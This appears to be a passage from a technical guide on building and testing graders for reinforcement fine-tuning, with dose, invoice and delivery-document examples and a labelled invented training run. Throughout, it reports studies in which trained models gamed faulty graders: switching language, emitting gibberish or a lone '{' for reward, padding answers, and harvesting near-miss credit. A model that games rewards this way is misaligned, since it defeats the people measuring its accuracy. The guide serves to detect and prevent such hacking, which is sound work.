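A customer who moves to Bedrock can keep `to_mcg` unchanged but has to rewrite `grade`. In AWS's format, the function has to find and parse the model's JSON itself and return each conversation's `id` with an `aggregate_reward_score`. Bedrock also accepts separate measurements, which are a convenient place to record whether the dose was readable.

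### How often exact checks reject right answers

The main objection to exact checks is that people can write a correct answer in more ways than a programmer expects. For example, the dose grader rejects the correct answer "500 micrograms" because "micrograms" isn't in its table. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from mathematics, where researchers use automatic checkers to train and test models on a large scale.

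Improving the checker can raise scores substantially. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes rescoring 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems with a better checker. On average, the models gained credit for 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because those models usually put the answer in a box, a notation the old checker couldn't read.

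*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared three widely used rule-based checkers with GPT-4o's judgment of the same answers. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99 percent of the time. But they accepted only 86 percent of the right answers on average, and 78 percent on one of the harder datasets. They did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, they accepted fewer than 60 percent of the right answers.

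Xu and colleagues looked at 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5 percent were right, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The 38.5 percent is a share of rejected answers, not the checker's overall error rate. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer or reference, followed by formatting and notation.

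Xin's results suggest that much of the problem is easy to fix. The test rewrote correct answers in 43 ways, most of which left the meaning unchanged. The four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the equivalent versions. For the default configuration of Math-Verify, the checker that Hugging Face adopted, 93.0 percent of the failures came from spacing and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end. A few lines of code would fix most of those failures, although the variations were artificial and real models don't produce all of them equally often.

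Wrong rejections should be less common for dates and doses in a fixed field, which have far fewer valid forms than a mathematical expression. Free-text diagnoses have more valid forms, and wrong rejections may be as common for them as for science questions.

### What wrong rejections cost

When the check rejects a right answer, training treats it as a failure, so a group that contains a right answer may appear to contain none. If 10 percent of answers are right, a group of eight has a 57 percent chance of containing at least one. If the check randomly rejects 14 percent of right answers, the average rate in Huang and colleagues' tests, the chance that the group contains an accepted right answer falls to 51 percent. If it rejects half of them, the chance is 34 percent. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker accepted no answers for 50 percent of the prompts, while the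 language models they used to check answers accepted none for 35 percent.

To measure the effect on the trained model, Xu and colleagues added a small language model that could overrule the checker's rejections. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 51.8 to 54.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Rule-based checker | With the small model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | +10.0 |
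| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | +1.0 |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | −1.2 |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | +0.8 |

Nearly all the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. On the other three tests, the average gain was only 0.2 points. The training questions also came from a set on which the checker was known to make mistakes. However, the other three tests used the same rule-based checker for scoring, and it may have missed some right answers in unusual forms. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained an average of 1.6 points on those three tests.

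When Huang and colleagues added a language model in a similar way, the score on six tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3 percent. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compared the two kinds of checker in training and found that the choice mattered most when the answers were hard to verify. Either kind worked when the answers were mainly numerical, which is encouraging for customers whose references are amounts, dates or doses.

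### Why false positives are usually worse

The case for exact checks depends on wrong rejections doing less harm than wrong acceptances. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates in one number:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Their analysis predicts that if errors are random, the model still learns when J is above zero, but more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero wrong answers come to dominate its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites error rates for two checkers on a mathematics test. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2 percent of the right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong ones, so its J is 0.50.

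The formula gives false positives and false negatives the same weight, but in Rad and colleagues' experiments on programming tasks, false positives lowered the trained model's score more. With J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. It scored 20.8 when there were no errors.

The difference grows when the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 percent. They then built one fault at a time into the checker:

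| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | Slower, but reaches similar accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower, but accuracy still improves |
| Accepts numbers within a set percentage of the right one | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts such numbers on one side of the right one only | Worse than accepting both sides |
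| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

The models learned to avoid whatever triggered the wrong rejections. When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to add repeated English words that fooled the language detector.

The third fault resembles a similarity reward because it rewards near misses. By about step 50, nearly all the wrong answers were within the tolerance, so almost every answer received the same reward and training had no differences to learn from. This is some of the most direct evidence that crediting near misses can stop a model from learning to be exact. However, the tolerances were wide (10 and 100 percent), and a near miss received the same reward as a right answer. A similarity grader usually scores the right answer slightly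 higher, so the model might keep improving for longer.

The one-sided tolerance accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the two-sided one, but it led to worse results. Egashira and colleagues think it pushed the models towards guessing consistently too high or consistently too low. A grader with a low error rate before training can therefore still produce poor results, so a customer needs to know which wrong answers the grader accepts as well as how many.

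False negatives do more damage when they affect a whole category than when they are spread randomly over all the examples. If a checker can't read amounts in euros, the model gets no reward for any contract in euros and learns nothing from those examples.

### Reducing wrong rejections

The easiest remedy is to widen the normalization, starting with spaces and final punctuation. The customer can then run the starting model on a few hundred prompts and read the answers that the grader rejected. Any valid form that appears frequently is worth a conversion rule or an entry in the list of aliases. For the dose grader, accepting "micrograms" takes one new line in the table.

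A language model can then handle answers that the rules don't cover. Xu and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and consulted it only after the rule-based checker had rejected an answer, which made training about 6 percent slower. Huang and colleagues' version made training take 25.7 percent longer. This arrangement can recover right answers that the rules rejected, but it also gives every wrong answer a second chance to be accepted. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often their small model accepts a wrong answer.

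Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their second checker to recognize more right answers, and it improved on a fixed set of examples. After about 450 training steps, however, the model being trained began to earn rewards for a single "{" or long strings of gibberish. The reward rose sharply while real accuracy fell. A different checker, which gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, didn't have this problem.

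For amounts, dates and doses, the customer can avoid most of this risk by distinguishing a mismatch from a conversion failure. If the program converts the answer to 5,000 micrograms and the reference to 500, the answer is wrong and no language model is needed. The model is useful only when the program can't convert what's in the field, such as "half a milligram". Even then, a simple rule should first reject any field without a letter or digit. Names and diagnoses are different, because a mismatch may only mean that the alias list is incomplete.

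Keeping the language model out of the reward is safer still. The customer can have it review rejected answers between training jobs, ask a person to confirm the ones it marks as correct, and add the confirmed answers to the rules. The model being trained then never gets a reward from the language model's mistakes. This works well when the same few unusual forms keep appearing, but poorly when nearly every correct answer is worded differently.

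### When normalization goes too far

Every conversion rule treats some different strings as the same, so a bad rule can make a wrong answer match. Stripping punctuation is the most familiar example. It removes the minus sign from "-3.5", as RapidFuzz's preprocessor does. Other cleaning steps cause similar errors:

| Cleaning step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Convert to lower case | 5 MW | 5 mw, the same as 5 mW |
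| Convert to a whole number | 00123 | 123 |
| Keep only the number | 5 mcg | 5, the same as 5 mg |
| Apply Unicode's NFKC normalization | 10² | 102 |

NFKC is a standard way to replace special characters with plain ones. It merges the two versions of "µ", which helps with units, but it also turns a raised 2 into an ordinary 2.

The customer can catch many of these mistakes by running the conversion function on every distinct reference in the dataset and listing all the groups of references that end up the same. Someone then checks whether the references in each group mean the same thing. "$1,250,000" and "$1,250,000.00" belong together, but "-3.5" and "3.5" don't. This test only finds collisions between values in the data, so the customer should add variants with a changed sign, unit or decimal point.

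### The acceptance test

Before training, the customer should test the finished grader on answers that a person has marked right or wrong. Most of these should be real outputs from the starting model. The near-miss test set can supply difficult wrong answers, and the customer should add some empty and malformed ones. The person marking the answers shouldn't see the grader's results, which could influence the labels.

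The result should be two separate rates:

False positive rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

False negative rate = right answers rejected / all right answers

A grader can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. If 90 percent of the model's answers are wrong, a grader that rejects everything is 90 percent accurate, but its false negative rate is 100 percent.

Here is a small test of the dose grader with the reference "0.5 mg":

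| Answer | Person's label | Grader's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg | Right | 1 | |
| 0.50 mg | Right | 1 | |
| 500 mcg | Right | 1 | |
| 0.0005 g | Right | 1 | |
| 500 micrograms | Right | 0 | False negative |
| 0,5 mg | Right | 0 | False negative |
| 5 mg | Wrong | 0 | |
| 500 mg | Wrong | 0 | |
| 0.5 mcg | Wrong | 0 | |
| 0.5 mL | Wrong | 0 | |
| 0.5 mg or 5 mg | Wrong | 0 | |
| 0.5 | Wrong | 0 | |

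The false positive rate is 0 out of 6 and the false negative rate is 2 out of 6. Adding "micrograms" to the unit table fixes one of the false negatives. For the decimal comma, it may be better to specify a decimal point in the prompt, because if the rule accepts decimal commas, "1,250 mg" could mean either 1.25 mg or 1250 mg.

Twelve answers are enough to find obvious faults but not to estimate an error rate. If a grader makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen answers, its true error rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For example, if it accepts none of 100 wrong answers, the limit on its false positive rate is about 3 percent, and if it accepts none of 300, the limit is 1 percent. This applies only to the real outputs, because the near misses and malformed answers aren't a random sample, and the customer should report results for those separately.

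*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) offers a useful model for the test. It tested a language model grader on 114 prepared answers to mathematics problems: 30 exact matches, 30 different answers, 30 empty ones, 14 in other notations, 4 with different spacing and 6 that were off by one. The grader's only mistake was accepting an empty answer. On another set of problems it made two more mistakes, also on empty answers, so it would have scored perfectly on a test without them.

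In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a checker for the output of scientific programs accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. It rejected all six because they represented the correct surface with a different mesh. Two people also judged 200 cases without seeing the checker's verdicts or the original labels. Measured against their judgments, the checker's false positive and false negative rates were both 2.0 percent. That false positive rate is about five times the 0.38 percent in the larger test, so a customer shouldn't rely only on prepared cases.

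For amounts, doses and identifiers, a reasonable standard is no false positives and a false negative rate of a few percent. If most of the false negatives have a single cause, such as a unit or currency the program can't read, the customer should fix it even when the overall rate is low. The customer should also rerun the whole test after every change to the grader, because a new alias or conversion rule can make the grader accept a wrong answer.

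## Checking a training run for near-miss learning

A grader can pass every test before training and still reward the wrong thing later, because after a few hundred updates the model writes answers that the tests didn't cover. The customer therefore has to measure correctness separately from the reward throughout the run.

### Why the usual dashboard misses the fault

Microsoft shows customers the average reward on the training prompts and on the validation prompts. Both should rise, and Microsoft treats a large divergence between them as a sign of reward hacking. This comparison can catch a model that has memorized its training prompts, because the model does worse on new ones. But near-miss answers earn just as much reward on new prompts. A model that writes the full sentence from the earlier invoice example, with one wrong digit in the total, scores 0.98 on invoices it has never seen. Because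 the same grader produces both averages, both can rise while correctness stays flat.

Other services give similar advice. *Monitor training*, a guide from Fireworks, which trains and hosts open-weight models, calls the reward curve the most important metric in RFT and describes a steady rise as healthy. AWS's *RFT evaluation* rates an average score between 0.8 and 1.0 as "Excellent" and considers the model ready for deployment, although it tells customers to set their own thresholds. The earlier model that gets one digit wrong in every contract total averages 0.90, so it would qualify.

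Keeping more logs from the same grader won't show whether it accepted wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for pass/fail graders that accept every right answer. Such a grader could accept exactly the same answers in two cases, one where they are all right and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the grader's verdicts, so the rewards, updates and logs would be the same in both cases.

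Moya and colleagues also built an extreme example. A small model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the wrong beginning and the right ending. After training, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. They had first taught the model to produce some of these wrong answers, so the experiment shows how large the gap between accepted and correct answers can get, but not how often it occurs.

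OpenAI gives better advice for model graders, which is to compare the grader's scores with human experts' evaluations. For amounts, dates and doses, a program can do most of the checking because the dataset already contains the right answers.

### Scoring every checkpoint twice

The procedure needs a second scorer that has no influence on training:

1. Before training, set aside about 400 prompts that appear in neither the training data nor the validation data.
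2. Write a strict check for them, preferably a normalized exact check that has passed its acceptance test. Never use it as any part of the reward.
3. Have the starting model and every saved checkpoint answer these prompts, with the same sampling settings each time.
4. Score each answer with both the reward grader and the strict check.
5. Plot the average reward and the strict accuracy on one chart.

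AWS lets the customer label each measurement a reward function returns as "Reward" if training uses it or "Metric" if it is only for reporting. To report the strict result without training on it, the customer has to label it "Metric" and leave it out of the overall score. On services without this option, the customer can run the checkpoints separately and score the saved answers on a laptop.

Checking only the final model is too late. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model known biases, such as a preference for certain words, and recorded when the trained model began to exploit them. Exploitation began as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another. It usually spread quickly once it started, so a check every 20 to 25 steps is sensible.

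When two graders score the same run, the direction of their curves matters more than the distance between them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a medical model every 20 steps with the judge used in training and with a stronger one. The training judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge that was merely stricter would give lower scores throughout, but its scores wouldn't fall while the other judge's rose.

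The same reasoning applies to a strict check that rejects some right answers, if it rejects about the same share of them at every checkpoint. If the model starts writing "1.25m" and the check can't parse it, measured accuracy will fall even if the answers are no worse, so the customer should also plot the share of answers the check can't parse.

### When the training score and independent judgement part

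Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured this kind of separation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each prompt had a rubric, a list of criteria such as the facts a medical answer should mention. A judge model decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

One study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which was more accurate. Every 25 steps, three stronger models graded the answers to 300 test prompts, but their grades were not used as rewards.

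With the weaker judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

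In 36 percent of the 53,447 wrong credits, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer that had only some of them. This resembles a similarity grader giving most of the credit for "5 mcg" when the reference is "5 mg". In the other cases, the judge credited something the answer hadn't stated or accepted a related but different claim.

In every run, the training score was highest at or near the last checkpoint, so it didn't show when to stop training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

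The study also gives a reason to write the strict check independently of the reward. On the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models rated the trained model better on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but rated the untrained model better on 78.4 percent without it. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model's answers had become longer and contained more false claims. A second scorer that overlooked the same errors as the first would have missed this. For example, if both the reward and the strict check use RapidFuzz's `default_process`, neither can detect a lost minus sign.

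The panel can make mistakes, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided the first problem by choosing a task whose right answer can be computed. Their model had to name which of ten features explained why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. One faulty grader checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize naming extra ones. The score from this grader reached 0.940 on 96 test cases, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Repeat runs with other software and models also lost accuracy, but by much less.

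### Other records to keep

The two curves show that something is wrong, but finding the cause takes more information. Most of these records need only the saved answers:

| Record | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers scoring 0.80 to 0.99, and how many of them are wrong | Both rise | The model is collecting credit for near misses |
| Answer length divided by reference length | Moves to 1, or well above it | The model is copying the references' length, or padding |
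| Stock phrases shared with the references | Become much more common | Wording is raising the reward |
| Errors by type | Wrong digits, units and names replace larger errors | Wrong answers are getting closer to the reference without becoming right |
| Rate of "Unknown" | Falls towards zero, even on unreadable documents | The model is guessing |
| Share of reward variation within a prompt that correctness explains | Stays low | The updates are mostly teaching something else |

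Each sign can have a harmless explanation. A model that learns a required format will use more stock phrases, and it may get digits wrong instead of making larger errors because it now reads the right line of the document. Partial credit is supposed to encourage this kind of progress. The signs become a problem if the reward keeps rising over several checkpoints but strict accuracy doesn't.

Checking only the length of answers can miss the fault. OpenAI's medical model padded its answers, but in one of Arunkumar and colleagues' runs the explanations shrank from 65 to 57 words while the number of features they named rose from 6.0 to 7.5. Reading answers one at a time can miss it too. Wang and colleagues tested two monitors that examined each training step separately, and both missed the hacking in three of six runs. Comparing early and late answers to the same prompt helps.

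The last record in the table requires several answers per prompt because GRPO compares answers only within a prompt. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) used groups of eight answers and found that only 16 to 18 percent of the variation in an ordinary rubric reward was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, so a correlation across the whole dataset could be high just because easy documents have both higher rewards and more right answers.

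To calculate the record, the customer finds the correlation ρ between reward and correctness for each prompt, averages these correlations, and squares the average. The customer leaves out prompts whose answers all receive the same reward, because they produce no update, and sets ρ to 0 for prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. Squaring each correlation before averaging would give about 14 percent (1/7) for groups of eight that contain both right and wrong answers, even when reward has nothing to do with correctness.

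Rad and colleagues calculate that, when a pass/fail grader makes random errors, the average advantage is higher for right answers than for wrong ones by J/σ. Here J is the share of right answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 42 percent of answers are right, and a rather poor grader accepts 30 percent of the wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of the right ones. Correctness would then explain about 35 percent of the variation in reward. If correctness explains less than 10 percent of the variation in a similarity reward, that reward is giving the model very little information about correctness.

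### How many answers to score and read

If a share p of n independent answers is right, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a checkpoint scores 42 percent on 100 answers, the margin of error is 9.7 percentage points, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 32 to 52 percent. That range is too wide to show whether a checkpoint has improved by a few points. With 400 answers, the margin falls to 4.8 points.

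The margin is larger if the answers aren't independent, such as when several questions concern the same contract. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error. Asking only one question per document avoids this. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from performance more generally. The margins here are for general performance, because the customer wants to know how the model will do on new documents.

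Using the same prompts at every checkpoint makes changes easier to detect, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains. Some documents are hard for every checkpoint, and comparing answers prompt by prompt removes much of the variation this causes.

When a program can do the strict scoring, people mainly need to check the program. A reasonable amount of reading is 150 answers from the starting model and 150 from any checkpoint where the curves separate:

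- 100 answers chosen at random from the 400, to find mistakes by the strict check;
- 50 answers chosen at random from the remaining wrong ones that score 0.80 to 0.99, to see what the model is getting wrong.

The reader should compare each answer with the source document, since the reference answer may be wrong. The reader shouldn't see the scores or know which checkpoint produced each answer. The 50 near misses aren't a representative sample, so an accuracy estimate shouldn't include them.

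Fireworks recommends inspecting 5 to 10 random answers every few epochs (passes through the data). That is enough to notice a broken grader, but if a fault affects 5 percent of answers, a sample of 10 will include none of them about 60 percent of the time.

The margin formula works badly when errors are rare. If the reader finds the strict check wrong on 2 of 100 answers, the formula gives an error rate between −0.7 and 4.7 percent, but an error rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of formula for fewer than a few hundred answers. The Wilson interval, an alternative for small samples, gives 0.6 to 7.0 percent.

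Free-text diagnoses may have no reliable strict check, so experts have to measure accuracy by grading samples of answers. With separate samples of 100 answers, accuracy would need to change by about 14 points before the difference was clear, or by about 7 points with samples of 400.

### An invented run with three checkpoints

Suppose a customer trains a model to answer one question about each scanned delivery document. The question may be about an amount, a weight or the name of the person who signed. The reference answers are full sentences, and the reward is the Indel ratio. The numbers below are invented and represent results on 400 held-out prompts, except for the last row, which uses eight answers per prompt.

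| Record | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Strict accuracy | 42% | 44% | 41% |
| Mean reward of right answers | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Mean reward of wrong answers | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Answers scoring 0.80 to 0.99 | 28% | 52% | 60% |
| Share of those that are wrong | 57% | 81% | 95% |
| Median length divided by reference length | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
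| Answers with the reference's full stock phrase | 12% | 70% | 96% |
| Wrong digits, units, names | 70, 24, 42 | 116, 33, 48 | 138, 36, 50 |
| "Unknown" | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Answers the strict check can't read | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Reward variation that correctness explains | 2% | 4% | 9% |

Strict accuracy didn't clearly change in this run, although the reward rose by 0.24. Between the start and step 200, 46 right answers became wrong and 42 wrong answers became right. That is a change of −1 point, with a margin of about 4.6 points, so a gain of more than about 4 points is unlikely. The run would still look excellent on the usual dashboard.

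The average rewards of right and wrong answers both rose by 0.24, and the gap between them stayed at 0.05, so the model must have learned something that raises both equally. The length and stock phrase records show that it learned the wording of the references. Unreadable answers are rare and haven't increased, so the strict check probably isn't causing the flat accuracy.

More of the wrong answers are now near misses. Digit, unit and name errors rose from 136 to 224, while the total number of wrong answers hardly changed. The model has also stopped answering "Unknown", even though some scans are hard to read.

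The last row gives limited reason to continue training. The model might begin to learn the amounts once its wording stops varying, but 96 percent of answers already use the full stock phrase, so little variation in wording remains. With an exact check, all the variation in reward would immediately come from whether answers are correct.

The customer should therefore stop the run and replace the reward with an exact check on the amount, the weight with its unit, or the name. Partial credit isn't necessary because, at 42 percent accuracy, about 99 percent of groups of eight would contain both right and wrong answers if all the prompts were equally hard.

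Fireworks advises customers who find reward hacking to stop, go back to the last good checkpoint and improve the grader. In this example, the best place to restart is the original model, because the later checkpoints are no more accurate and have lost the ability to say "Unknown". If accuracy had risen from 3 to 20 percent by step 100 and then stalled, the step 100 checkpoint would be worth keeping. It helps to save early checkpoints separately where possible, because a service that keeps only those with the highest reward may delete the useful ones.

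Before restarting, the customer can also test the new grader on the 236 wrong answers from step 200 of the failed run. It should reject all of them.

If the strict check becomes the new reward, it can no longer serve as the independent measure. The customer then needs another one, such as a check written separately by someone else or a fresh set of answers labelled by hand. Labels used to correct the training can't serve as the independent measure either. Moya and colleagues used correctness labels for a quarter of the accepted answers to steer their digit-replacement model away from errors, and it reached 95.2 percent correct on test prompts. They could trust that figure because the correction hadn't used those prompts.
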